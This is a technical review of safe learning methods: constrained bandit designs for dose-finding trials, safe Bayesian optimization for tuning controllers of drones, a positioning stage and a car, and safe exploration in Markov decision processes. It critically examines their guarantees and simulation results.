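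The simulations used six doses, a target toxicity of 0.30 and 36 patients in groups of three, and repeated each of nine scenarios 2,000 times. The table shows the scenario in which the toxicities were 0.05, 0.12, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50.

| Design | Recommended the MTD | Patients given a dose above the target |
|---|---|---|
| CRM | 53.9% | 28.6% |
| Thompson sampling with a rising curve | 47.2% | 33.2% |
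| TS(0.05) | 51.5% | 26.0% |
| TS_A | 44.3% | 15.7% |
| Thompson sampling, unrelated doses | 20.2% | 29.2% |

Without the assumption of a rising curve, Thompson sampling did little better than picking a dose at random. TS_A gave about six patients a dose above the target, compared with about ten under the CRM, but it found the MTD less often. Aziz and colleagues count five scenarios out of nine in which TS_A recommended the MTD more often than the CRM, but in two of those the difference was 0.1 percentage points, well within simulation error, and three of its losses were by 7 to 10 points. The case for TS_A is therefore that it exposes fewer patients to high doses.

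TS_A checks every dose before giving it, but the check is loose. The phase I/II version, tested with 60 patients, allows a dose that is up to 90% likely to exceed the toxicity limit of 0.35. By contrast, the simulated trials in *U-DESPE* (2025), a method for choosing dosing regimens in cancer trials, bar a dose once the probability that its toxicity exceeds 0.33 reaches 25%. No theorem bounds the number of patients who get an excessive dose under TS_A.

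Kojima (2022) raises a related problem in *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*. With so few patients, posteriors have heavy tails and random draws from them vary too much. He therefore also considers regularised sampling and greedy rules based on the posterior mean or median, which brings the method back towards the continual reassessment method (CRM).

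### Limits on average toxicity

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, maximise the number of patients the drug helps while requiring the average toxicity over the whole trial to stay below a threshold θ with probability at least 1 − δ. This constraint is a total budget, so doses with toxicity below θ for some patients can offset doses with toxicity above θ for others.

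Their algorithm, SEEDA, first gives every dose once, including the most toxic. It then estimates a toxicity curve and gives the dose with the highest optimistic estimate of efficacy in an admissible set. As in the CRM example, each dose has a number between 0 and 1, and its modelled toxicity is that number raised to a power a shared by all doses. SEEDA admits a dose if its modelled toxicity is at most θ when a = â + α, where â is the estimate of a and α is its margin of error.

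This test is optimistic, because a higher power means a lower toxicity, though Shen and colleagues describe the doses it admits as safe with high confidence. Suppose â is 1, α is 0.6 and θ is 0.35. A dose with an estimated toxicity of 0.50 passes, because 0.5 to the power 1.6 is 0.33, which is below θ. The paper's lemmas prove that SEEDA rarely leaves out a safe dose and that it excludes unsafe ones once it has enough patients. The bound on the expected number of unsafe doses it gives doesn't grow with the length of the trial, but with two unsafe doses and a tolerance of 0.1, one term of the bound is already 100 patients.

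As printed, the theorem on average toxicity covers trials of any length and any positive margin, which can't be right. In one of the paper's own tests, the five doses have toxicities of 0.01, 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95. After SEEDA has given each dose once, the average toxicity is 0.41, regardless of patients' outcomes.

The main simulation had six doses with toxicities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, a toxicity threshold of 0.35, and 300 groups of three patients. SEEDA recommended one of the two best doses, which were equally effective, in 94.6% of 1,000 repetitions. A version that assumes efficacy rises and then levels off recommended the lower, less toxic of the two in 86.6%. The average toxicity under SEEDA works out to about 0.20, below the threshold, but 17% of patients, or about 155 out of 900, got a dose above it.

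The comparison with older designs is weaker than it looks. Shen and colleagues report that the CRM usually recommended the dose with a toxicity of 0.45, but that toxicity is the closest to 0.35, which makes the dose the MTD by the CRM's definition. They also report that the 3+3 design recommended the most toxic dose in 22.8% of trials, but under the rule described above this would happen in about 1%. The same sequence of 3+3 percentages appears in their results for two other problems with different toxicities, so at least some of them must be wrong.

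Lee, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Constrained Learning for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, extend this approach to subgroups of patients, each with its own limit on average toxicity. Their algorithm, C3T-Budget, can also turn patients away to save places for the subgroup it would learn most from. In a simulation with three subgroups, it chose 400 patients from up to 1,200 arrivals. It recommended the wrong dose for a subgroup 4.7% of the time, compared with 24.7% for UCB and 80% for the 3+3 design. Average toxicity was 0.19, compared with 0.32 for UCB. But C3T-Budget uses the same optimistic test as SEEDA and starts by giving every dose once in every subgroup, which put five of the first 18 patients treated on doses above the threshold.

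In *SDF-Bayes*, Lee, Shen and colleagues (2021) present a later design for combinations of two drugs. They note that phase I trials often recruit fewer than 100 patients and cite one that tested 20 combinations on 50 patients. The design picks the combination most likely to be the MTD, provided that its pessimistic toxicity estimate is within a limit that is updated for each patient. The limit is (target + margin) × t minus the pessimistic estimates for the combinations already given, summed over earlier patients, where t is the number of patients including the next one.

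Suppose the target plus margin is 0.35 and each earlier combination has a pessimistic toxicity of 0.15. By the fifth patient, the allowance is 5 × 0.35 − 4 × 0.15 = 1.15. A probability can't exceed 1, so the safety test no longer excludes any combination. The fifth patient is then protected only by the low chance that a very toxic combination will look like the MTD. The guarantee limits only the average toxicity, as estimated from the posterior, and holds only if the allowance has never gone negative.

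### How many patients a certificate takes

Applying a safety limit to each patient's dose would require strong evidence that the dose's toxicity, its probability of causing a toxic reaction, is below, say, 0.30. Nine patients without a reaction would give 95% confidence, because this would happen only 0.7⁹ = 4% of the time if the toxicity were 0.30. But a dose with a true toxicity of 0.25 is safe and would still pass this test only 7.5% of the time.

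Adding patients raises a safe dose's chance of being certified very slowly. With 36 patients on the same dose, the dose is certified only if at most five have reactions, and a dose with a toxicity of 0.25 meets that condition about 8% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 500 patients on that dose. A dose exactly at the target would be certified at most 5% of the time, however large the trial. A learner that gave only certified doses would therefore almost never give the MTD, which by definition lies close to the limit.

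It also couldn't begin without information from other doses. Monotonicity, the assumption that toxicity rises with dose, supplies only half of what the learner needs. If a dose is safe, so are all lower ones, and if it is too toxic, so are all higher ones. But evidence that one dose is safe says nothing about the next one up. (M-SafeOpt gets that evidence from its Gaussian process.)

A dose-response model has to limit how steeply toxicity can rise. If the next dose can add at most 0.10, the learner needs to show that the current dose is below 0.20, which takes 14 patients without a reaction. A dose with a toxicity of 0.10 passes this test only 23% of the time. In practice the CRM's curve is used for this, but it gives a best estimate instead of a guaranteed limit, and the physicians' guesses determine much of its shape.

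The starting dose also has to come from outside the trial, so the action treated as known to be safe is only predicted to be safe. In draft guidance from 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages developers to choose the starting dose using quantitative models of how the drug works in the body, as part of a move away from relying on animal toxicology.

Dose-finding trials collect so little data that wrong recommendations are common with any design. Xu, Zhang and Mu (2022) put the success rate of current designs at 30–80% with 30 patients (*A dose-finding design for phase I clinical trials*).

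### Late reactions and different patients

In the bandit model, the learner sees each outcome before making its next choice. In a trial, doctors watch each patient for a fixed period. If that period is four weeks and they wait for every result, a trial of 36 patients in groups of three takes 48 weeks. If they don't wait, they must choose doses while some results are missing, and counting the patients still being watched as free of toxicity would make the doses look safer than they are. A variant of the CRM called TITE-CRM counts a patient who is halfway through the period without a toxic reaction as roughly half an observation, which can still underestimate toxicity if most reactions come late.

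Some toxic reactions appear only after the observation period ends, so the trial doesn't record them. If a dose causes toxic reactions in 30% of patients and half of those reactions are late, nine patients in a row will show no reaction during the period 23% of the time, compared with 4% if none were late. The confidence bounds above don't cover this error because they assume the recorded outcomes are correct.

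Patients also differ in the doses they can tolerate. Lee and colleagues cite a trial of irinotecan, a cancer drug, that arrived at doses of 350 mg/m² for two genetic groups and 200 mg/m² for a third. If a dose has a toxicity probability of 0.10 for half the patients and 0.50 for the other half, investigators who pool them will see an average of 0.30 and may judge the dose well chosen. Separating the groups removes this error but divides an already small sample.

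*A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) shares information between subtrials to try to recover some of that loss. Each subtrial starts at the lowest dose and then gives the dose with the highest expected utility among those admissible under its model. This has the structure of a greedy learner restricted to an estimated safe set. Sharing reduces the number of patients needed only to the extent that the groups are alike.

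### Objections to adaptive allocation

The standard alternative to a bandit is to assign patients to treatments at random in fixed proportions. A bandit gives more patients the treatment that is doing well, but this yields less information about the other. If 100 patients split 90 to 10 instead of 50 to 50, the variance of the estimated difference is 2.8 times as large. In *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013) call this loss of statistical power a major drawback. If a trial can't show that a drug works, many later patients may not receive it. Bias is also a concern. In *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, Smith and Villar (2017) describe combining patient benefit with a rigorous, unbiased comparison as highly challenging.

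These objections are strongest for later trials that compare a drug with standard care. In phase I, assigning patients evenly across all doses is hard to defend, since some would get doses far too toxic and others doses too weak to help. Aziz and colleagues argue on these grounds that doctors have to choose doses sequentially. Shen and colleagues add that people in phase I cancer trials have often exhausted other treatments and hope to benefit. These are good arguments for learning as the trial goes along, but they don't justify giving every dose once, as SEEDA does, since the CRM can adapt without doing so.

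Turning patients away also raises a fairness problem. A version of C3T-Budget that favours subgroups where the drug seems to work achieved higher average efficacy (0.58 against 0.50), but its error rate in the least responsive subgroup rose from 5% to 20%. This may be a sensible use of a small budget, but it may also leave a subgroup without a reliable answer because its early results were poor.

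### What regulators ask for

The FDA has moved away from the MTD as the goal of cancer trials. In 2021 it launched Project Optimus to reform "the dosing paradigm in oncology drug development" (Shah, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*). The FDA's final guidance (2024), which has the same title, explains that many modern cancer drugs act on a specific molecular target. A dose below the MTD may work as well with fewer side effects. Patients may also take the drug for months or years, so mild but persistent diarrhoea can matter as much as a brief severe reaction.

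The non-binding guidance recommends comparing several dosages in a randomised, parallel-group trial. Developers should look at how many patients interrupt, reduce or stop treatment, and should set rules in advance for halting the trial if toxicity is excessive. The trial needs enough patients to assess each dosage but doesn't have to prove that one is statistically superior. The FDA allows some adaptation, such as closing a dosage group after an interim review or adding patients to lower doses during the dose-finding stage.

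This supports the objective of SEEDA's second version and of Aziz and colleagues' phase I/II design, which is to find the lowest dose with the best efficacy. But both use a single yes-or-no toxicity outcome, which leaves out most of what the FDA wants developers to measure. *Estimands for Early Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology* (2025) shows that the way a trial defines its outcomes can change which dose is best. For example, if a trial counts stopping treatment because of toxicity as a failure, a patient who stops for that reason gets the lowest possible utility score.

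The FDA is still revising its approach. In June 2026 it published draft guidances on subjects including innovative trial designs and first-in-human doses, according to AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026).

### Use in real trials

There is no clear evidence that anyone has run a dose-finding trial with one of these constrained bandit designs. The papers on TS_A, SEEDA, C3T-Budget and SDF-Bayes present simulated trials. Some of the simulations draw on real data, but the data sets used for SEEDA contained no toxicity outcomes, so Shen and colleagues simulated those. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) includes an overview of machine-learning methods that mentions simulations and a benchmark but no use in a real trial. A hospital or drug company could still have used such a design without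 describing it as a bandit.

Of the designs already used in clinical trials, the CRM is the closest to a constrained bandit. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012) reviewed 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*. The 3+3 design was used in 49% of the trials, a faster escalation scheme in 42%, and modified versions of the CRM in 7%, or about six trials. These figures are old, but in 2019 Aziz and colleagues still described the 3+3 design as common.

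Convenience may be part of the reason. *Recent innovations in adaptive trial designs* describes a compromise called BOIN, which sets toxicity boundaries in advance, so doctors can look up in a table whether to raise or lower the dose. With SEEDA and SDF-Bayes, someone has to refit a model after each patient or group.

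## Can a whole controller be treated as one bandit action?

In a dose-finding trial, there is one decision and one outcome per patient. A drone in flight needs dozens of decisions a second, and each one changes the drone's position, speed and tilt, which affect the next decision. The simplest way to fit such a machine into the bandit model is to have a controller, a fixed rule that turns sensor readings into commands, make the decisions in flight. The learner chooses only the controller's settings, before take-off.

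A basic rule for reaching and holding a position is

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂v,

where x is the drone's position, r the target, v the speed and u the tilt to command. The gain k₁ sets how hard the drone heads for the target, and k₂ damps the movement. The learner picks a pair of gains, lets the drone fly for a few seconds, and calculates from the recording one number for performance and one for each safety limit. The pair of gains is now a bandit action, and the whole flight, called an episode, is one round.

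In their September 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues say that treating a whole controller as one action turns a dynamic problem into a static one. The learner needs no model of the machine and can tune a proprietary controller whose inner workings are secret. Tens of trials may be enough, whereas deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to make every decision, typically needs millions of interactions.

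### What has to hold

The safety number has to cover the whole episode. For a limit of 0.5 rad/s on how fast the drone rotates, it can be

g(a) = 0.5 − (highest angular velocity during the flight),

which is negative if the drone breaks the limit even for an instant. An average over the flight could hide a brief, violent swing. The episode also has to be long enough for trouble to show. If an oscillation starts at 0.1 rad/s and grows by 20% a second, it reaches only 0.25 after five seconds, but it passes 0.5 before the ninth.

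Each episode also has to start under similar conditions, because the bandit model assumes that repeating an action gives results from the same distribution. Small differences in starting position can be treated as noise, but a bent propeller or a draining battery changes the function the learner is trying to estimate. Someone therefore has to be able to reset the machine after every trial.

Even then, the usual theorem guarantees only that the noise-free value g(a) is safe, so what it implies for actual flights depends on the source of the noise. If the noise is sensor error, a controller with g(a) ≥ 0 did stay within the limit. But if the flights themselves vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1 rad/s, a controller whose peak averages 0.45 will exceed the limit of 0.5 in about 31% of flights without violating the theorem's constraint. Stenger and colleagues define the problem more strictly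 and require the measured value to meet the limit in every trial.

### The first quadrotor test

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) presented the first use of safe Bayesian optimization on a real robot. In each five-second trial, a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, had to move one metre sideways. The learner started from a stable but slow pair of controller gains and searched among 10,000 pairs, including some that would certainly crash the drone.

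Safety here meant only that a controller must not perform much worse than the starting one, as measured by a cost that was a weighted sum of tracking errors and control effort. (The printed formula requires a cost 5% lower than the starting controller's, which would make that controller itself unsafe.) The researchers reasoned that an unstable controller would fall below the performance threshold.

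In 30 trials, the learner never tried a pair of gains that performed below the threshold, and it found a pair that made the drone move visibly faster and more smoothly, though the paper gives no percentage for the improvement. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with the pair it was least certain about, which makes the drone unstable.

The learner used SafeOpt without its Lipschitz constant and set the confidence multiplier β to 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 paper that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. If the model were exactly right and every trial lay on the edge of the certified set, β = 2 would allow an average of 0.7 violations in 30 trials. Cautious assumptions about smoothness may have helped, since the length scale was only 0.05 while each gain could vary over a range of 0.7.

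### Why performance is a poor measure of safety

The 2016 paper shows a risk of using one number to measure both performance and safety. The researchers switched to a nonlinear controller with two settings, a time constant (lower means more aggressive) and a damping ratio. They measured performance by the drone's average distance from its target. With a safety limit on that distance alone, the learner certified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe, because aggressive controllers reach the target quickly. But aggressive controllers also amplify measurement errors, and the drone crashed badly enough to end the experiment.

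SafeOpt-MC, the method in this paper, gives each safety limit its own function. After every flight, the learner updates a model of performance and a model of each constraint. It uses the performance model alone to find certified settings that might be the best, and the constraint models to find those that might help enlarge the certified set. As in SafeOpt, it then tries the most uncertain of these settings, which is now the one with the widest confidence interval for any of the functions.

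The theorem has the same form as SafeOpt's: with probability at least 1 − δ, all the constraints hold in every trial. But each flight yields several measurements, and the β the theorem requires grows with the information they could contain, so adding constraints makes the learner more cautious about every constraint. To compare interval widths in different units, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling each width by how much the analyst expects that function to vary.

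The experiments again left out the Lipschitz constant. Instead, to find settings whose trial might enlarge the certified set, the learner updates the model as if the trial had returned its most favourable plausible result, then checks whether any new setting would pass. It may have to repeat this calculation for many settings before each trial.

With the limit of 0.5 rad/s added, the learner stopped before reaching the dangerous time constants. It tried higher damping ratios instead, which let it lower the time constant slightly and still meet the limit. The margin was small, since the drone could hardly make the movement with a peak below 0.4 rad/s.

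### One controller for several speeds

Berkenkamp and colleagues then had the drone follow a circle of one-metre radius at 1 m/s, with limits of 0.2 m on average tracking error and 0.5 rad/s on angular velocity. The learner tried only safe settings and found a controller that followed the circle much more closely than the initial controller did.

To fly faster, they treated speed as a context, a condition that the learner knows before each episode but does not tune. A flight at one speed then gives evidence about similar settings at similar speeds. They always chose the highest speed for which the model could certify at least one controller, and so raised the speed to 1.8 m/s. Beyond that, no setting could keep the tracking error within its limit.

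The best controller at 1 m/s was aggressive, and the same settings became unsafe at higher speeds. The theorem for changing contexts assumes that the learner always has a certified controller for the current context. An engineer can ensure this when the context is something they control, such as speed, but not when it is something they can't, such as the weather.

### A precision machine

In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) tuned four gains on an industrial stage that positions objects to within a fraction of a micrometre. They limited its average position error and its vibration at high frequencies. Each trial took only 1.2 seconds, so computing time mattered more than the number of trials.

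Zagorowska and colleagues replaced SafeOpt's grid of settings with numerical searches over continuous settings and compared this version with grid-based SafeOpt, GoOSE and the manufacturer's automatic tuner. The errors in the table are on a common scale, and lower is better.

| Method | Position error | Tuning time |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's tuner | 52.6 | 2 minutes |
| SafeOpt on a grid | 136.7 | 253 minutes (50 trials) |
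| GoOSE | 31.7 | 18 minutes (100 trials) |
| SafeOpt without a grid | 23.3 | 37 minutes (100 trials) |

The researchers stopped the grid version after 50 trials because the computation time between trials had grown to 20 minutes. By then, the machine had moved for about one minute in total. The version of SafeOpt without a grid cut the error by 56% compared with the manufacturer's tuner.

Each error is averaged over ten stage positions but comes from a single tuned controller per method, so the ranking of the two best methods could change in another run. The comparison also includes no count of safety violations. All three learning methods used β = 3, chosen because values of at least 2 often work in practice.

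### A car on a test track

LoSBO certifies actions as safe using only a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended it to several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. Each episode was one lap of a closed track, at about 55 km/h on the straights.

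The car had to stay within 2 m of its planned path. To test stability, the researchers also gave the controller a false signal, on the longest straight, that the car was suddenly 1 m off course, imitating a gust of wind or a jerk of the wheel. The car's rate of turn afterwards had to stay below 0.2 rad/s. Without this test, a controller that followed the bends closely but swerved from side to side after a disturbance might have looked safe.

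In the first experiment, the learner tuned one parameter over 15 laps and improved a combined measure of tracking error by 70%. In the second, it started from a reasonable controller found in the first, tuned all three parameters over 13 laps, and improved the measure by another 28%. Neither experiment had a safety violation.

The Lipschitz constants came from simulation and expert judgment. With each parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, the constant for deviation from the path was 4 in the first experiment and 10 in the second. If the car strays at most 0.8 m from its path on one lap and the noise limit is 0.1 m, the certified margin is 2 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.1 m. This certifies settings up to 0.275 away with a constant of 4, but only 0.11 away with a constant of 10.

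The real test didn't fully meet the method's assumptions. The researchers later found in the logs that communication faults had given the learner some false measurements. They take the results as a sign that the method is robust, but the guarantee holds only while every error stays below the noise limit. If a false value exceeded that limit, the guarantee can't explain the safe outcome.

The car also kept driving while the learner chose the next settings, so each lap began with whatever tracking error the previous controller had left. To stay safe during this overlap, the learner used only completed laps to certify settings.

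Menn and colleagues ran 100 simulations each with one, two and three parameters. Neither their Lipschitz method nor SafeOpt-MC broke a limit, and the two performed about equally well when the learner waited for each lap's result. The simulations therefore give no evidence that the Lipschitz method is safer in practice. Its advantage, as with LoSBO, is that certification doesn't depend on the kernel. Menn and colleagues report that refitting the kernel during a run with SafeOpt-MC had led to violations in earlier work.

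### How engineers use these methods now

Stenger and colleagues list applications of safe Bayesian optimization to quadrotors, rotating drives, walking robots and cars. Many engineers set β by rule of thumb and fix the kernel before the run, although it is often unclear how to choose a kernel for an unknown machine. One team tuning a race car reported safety violations caused by wrong kernel settings.

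One hardware run without a violation is weak evidence that such choices are safe. In the simulations of SafeOpt described earlier, β = 2 led to violations in about 4% of runs on average. At that rate, about 96% of single runs would show no violation. Stenger and colleagues point out that the field has no standard set of test problems for controllers, which makes it hard to combine results from different machines.

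Many engineers require only the final controller to meet the limits and allow trials to break them. The review calls this constrained Bayesian optimization. It is reasonable if a violation overheats a motor for a few seconds, but not if it destroys the machine.

### Backup controllers

An episode takes time, so an engineer can interrupt a trial that is going wrong. GoSafe uses this to look for controllers in separate safe regions, which SafeOpt cannot reach. While a new controller runs, GoSafe monitors the machine's state and switches to a known backup controller if danger is close.

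The handover has to come early enough for the backup controller to keep the system safe. Suppose a drone approaches a wall at 2 m/s and the backup controller can brake at 4 m/s². The drone needs 0.5 m to stop. If the monitor checks the position every 0.1 seconds, the drone can travel another 0.2 m before the monitor reacts, so the backup has to take over at least 0.7 m from the wall. At an approach speed of 4 m/s, that distance rises to 2.4 m.

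If the new controller completes the episode without the backup taking over, it has shown that it can stay within the limits under those conditions. After allowing for noise, the learner can use it as a second starting point and explore around it as SafeOpt would. If the backup takes over, the learner knows that the new controller needed help but has no valid measurement of its performance.

Stenger and colleagues discuss the same gap in the data when experiments end in a crash. A common remedy is to record a fixed penalty, but this can create a sudden drop that a Gaussian process models badly. Another is to record a pessimistic prediction from the model.

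A backup still requires prior knowledge. The engineer no longer has to know that the new controller is safe, but does have to know which states the backup can recover from. There may be no controller that can save a drone that has flipped over close to the ground, for example. The monitor also needs fast and reliable measurements of the state.

### What the certificate covers

Treating a controller as one action works only when the controller has few settings, typically fewer than ten, according to Stenger and colleagues. The rule's structure also limits what tuning can achieve. If no pair of gains in the formula above lets the drone fly through a narrow gap, more trials won't help.

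The learner also discards most of the data from each trial. Each five-second flight of the quadrotor produced 350 measurements of its state, which the learner reduced to one or two numbers. If the quadrotor starts to oscillate in the first second, the learner can't adjust the gains until the flight is over, and the safety number doesn't show when the oscillation began.

Finally, a certificate applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Berkenkamp and colleagues flew indoors, where overhead cameras tracked the drone's position accurately. A controller tuned there may fail outdoors, where wind pushes the drone and position readings are less accurate. Including wind speed as a context would help only if the learner could measure it and it stayed roughly constant during each episode. In the car experiments, the simulated gust came only on a straight, so the trials did not test how the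 controller would recover from a gust in a bend.

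## Which guarantees survive when actions change the state?

Treating a whole controller as one action works because someone resets the machine after each trial. Without a reset, each action also affects what the learner can do next. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this with a set of states and a set of actions for each state. Taking action a in state s yields a reward or cost that depends on both, and moves the learner to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

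### Harmless now, harmful later

Suppose a car can be on the road, on ice or in a ditch. From the road, it can stay there or drive onto the ice. Once on the ice, it slides into the ditch whether it brakes, steers or accelerates. The ditch has a cost of 1, the road and the ice have a cost of 0, and the limit is 0.5.

A bandit certificate for driving onto the ice would correctly bound the cost of that step, which is 0, but the car would be in the ditch one step later. More data would not help, because the certificate does not cover the cost of later steps.

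A learner that knows the transitions can find such states by working backwards. It first removes every state above the limit. It then removes every state whose actions all risk leading to a removed state, and repeats this second step until there are no more to remove. In this example, it removes the ditch first and then the ice. The remaining states form a control-invariant set, meaning that in each of them at least one action is certain to keep the agent inside the set.

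An agent can stay safe forever and still be unable to keep exploring. A rover at the bottom of a crater might drive in circles without damage, but if it can't climb out, it learns nothing more about the rest of the map. An exploring agent therefore needs a safe route to whatever it wants to test and a safe route back. A bandit learner needs neither route because every arm is available in every round.

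### Certifying the way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds both requirements to SafeOpt. Its method, SafeMDP, assumes that transitions are deterministic and known to the agent, but that the agent doesn't know which states are safe. A state s is safe if a feature r(s) is at least h. The function r is assumed to have a bounded RKHS norm and a known Lipschitz constant. The agent starts in a set of safe states that it can travel between without leaving the set. This set can be a single state if the agent can stay there.

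SafeMDP then repeats these steps:

1. It certifies states by SafeOpt's rule, using only the lower bounds of states that the agent may already visit.
2. It lets the agent visit a certified state only if the agent can enter it in one move from the states already open to it, and can get back to them through certified states.
3. Among the states open to the agent, it picks the most uncertain one whose measurement might certify something new.
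4. It sends the agent there by the shortest certified route, measures r and updates the Gaussian process.

Suppose a rover can move from home to A or C. A leads to B, which leads home, while C leads only to D. The rover has certified A, B and C as safe, but not D. It may enter A because the whole route back through B is certified, even though it has never been to B. It may not enter C, even though C itself is certified, because the only way out is through D.

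SafeMDP's agent can't get stranded as long as the confidence bounds hold, because every newly added state has a certified route back to the older ones, and through them to all the others. Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP intersects its confidence intervals, so it never withdraws a certificate while the agent is away from its starting point.

The main theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every state on the agent's path is safe and that, after a finite number of measurements, the agent's safe set includes every state it could certify, reach and return from while knowing r only to within ε. The bound on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's and is just as loose. It doesn't include the moves between measurements, and the next state to measure may be far away.

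Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 × 70 metre area of Mars. The simulated rover moves between one-metre squares and can climb slopes of up to 30°. They cautiously set the limit at 25°, which allows a climb of 0.47 m per move. Downhill moves are always within the limit, so a move can be safe in one direction and unsafe in the other. The map includes a crater that the rover can enter but not leave.

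In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area the Mars rover could safely reach. Without the check that the rover could get back, it soon reached a spot with no safe route to its next target. With that check but no slope check, the rover crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move, because the model of its movements treats Mars as flat and every square as reachable.

The test shows why an agent needs both checks, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. It covers one piece of terrain, and the researchers had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration. They also certified states from the current confidence intervals without intersecting them with earlier ones. A state on the route home could therefore lose its certification while the rover was away, which the proof rules out.

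### When a move can slip

A rover on sand doesn't always go where it steers. Suppose from state x it gets home 90% of the time and slides into a gully 10% of the time. The gully doesn't damage the rover, but the rover can't get out. A planner that considers only the intended move would count x as a state the rover can return from.

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, allow random moves with known probabilities. As in SafeMDP, the safety function is unknown and has a bounded RKHS norm. The agent must start in a control-invariant safe set and always know which state it is in. To find the states it can return from, the method does the following:

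1. It starts with the states already open to the agent. It adds any certified state with an action that has some chance of landing in the set built so far and no chance of landing in an uncertified state. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add.
2. It withdraws certification from the states it didn't add, and starts again. It stops when a pass removes nothing.

In the example, the first pass keeps x because the gully is safe in itself, but removes the gully because no action there leads home. The second pass removes x because the rover might slide from it into the gully, which is no longer on the list.

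The agent can get back with probability one from every state that remains on the final list, but there is no upper limit on how long this takes. If each attempt works 35% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place, getting back takes about three attempts on average and more than ten about 1.3% of the time. The agent enters new states only through actions whose possible outcomes are all on the list.

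These rules depend on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. A one-in-a-million chance of sliding into the gully excludes x just as a 10% chance does. The guarantee therefore holds even if an engineer gets the probabilities wrong, but not if they leave out a possible outcome.

Shinde and colleagues ran 80 simulated trials on grids with unsafe regions. Each move went where the robot intended with probability 0.35, and otherwise to one of two neighbouring diagonals. Their method reached the goal in every trial without violating the safety limit. A version of GoOSE, which ignores randomness when it certifies states as safe, broke the limit in 65% of trials. With zero violations in 80 trials, the true violation rate for their method could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

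The same rules would not work with Gaussian noise, which makes every outcome possible, so no action is certain to stay inside a bounded set. For continuous states, Shinde and colleagues instead require the distribution of next states to look safe with a chosen margin, and they drop the requirement that the agent can return. In 425 trials, their method broke the limit 6.8% of the time, reached the goal 70% of the time, and did neither about 23% of the time. The GoOSE baseline broke the limit in about half of its trials. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of their method's violations and failures to poorly chosen Gaussian-process settings.

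The method is more cautious when the assumed noise is higher. In a simulation where a robot arm had to push past containers of unknown weight, raising the assumed noise variance from 0.000175 to 0.0002 reduced violations from two runs in 55 to none, but also reduced successes from 45 to 42.

### A policy in place of an arm

A reward floor needs no map of safe states. Wu and colleagues expected their conservative strategies to carry over to reinforcement learning, and Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, show that they do so quite directly when the agent acts in episodes of H steps that all begin in the same state. A policy takes the place of an arm, and its value V(π), the expected total reward over one episode, takes the place of the arm's mean. After every k episodes, the learner must satisfy

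V(π₁) + … + V(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α)·k·V(π_b),

where π_b is the baseline policy. If the baseline earns 0.5 a step, H is 10 and α is 0.1, each baseline episode adds 0.5 to the conservative budget. An untested policy might earn nothing, which would take 4.5 from the budget. The learner needs nine baseline episodes to cover that, just as it needed nine default plays in the bandit example, but nine episodes now last 90 steps.

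There are too many policies for the learner to test one at a time. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose an action for each state at each step. The learner therefore estimates the rewards and transition probabilities, and uses these estimates to compute a pessimistic value for any policy before trying it. Data from baseline episodes improve the same estimates.

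Unknown transitions and a longer horizon make learning slower. For S states and A actions, the best possible regret after m episodes is of order √(H³SAm), compared with √(Km) for a bandit with K arms. Putting H³SA in place of K in the earlier calculation of how debt rises and falls gives an added regret of order

H³SAΔ0 / (κ(κ + Δ0)),

where κ is the loss permitted per episode and Δ0 is the gap between the best policy's value and the baseline's. This is the bound that *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) reports for the reduction framework of Yang and colleagues. With one state and one step, H³SA is simply the number of arms. In the example it is 20,000. If κ is 0.5 and Δ0 is 1, the added regret is about 27,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Playing the baseline for 10,000 episodes would lose only 10,000, so the bound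 says nothing useful about a run of that length. Garcelon and colleagues' own bound on the number of baseline episodes contains H⁵S²A, which is 20 million here.

The transfer is less direct without episodes. A shopkeeper who tries a bad ordering policy may end up with empty shelves, and going back to the old policy won't restore the old income until new stock arrives. Playing the baseline may therefore not build up the budget at first. Garcelon and colleagues handle this by subtracting an allowance for the starting state each time the learner adopts a new policy.

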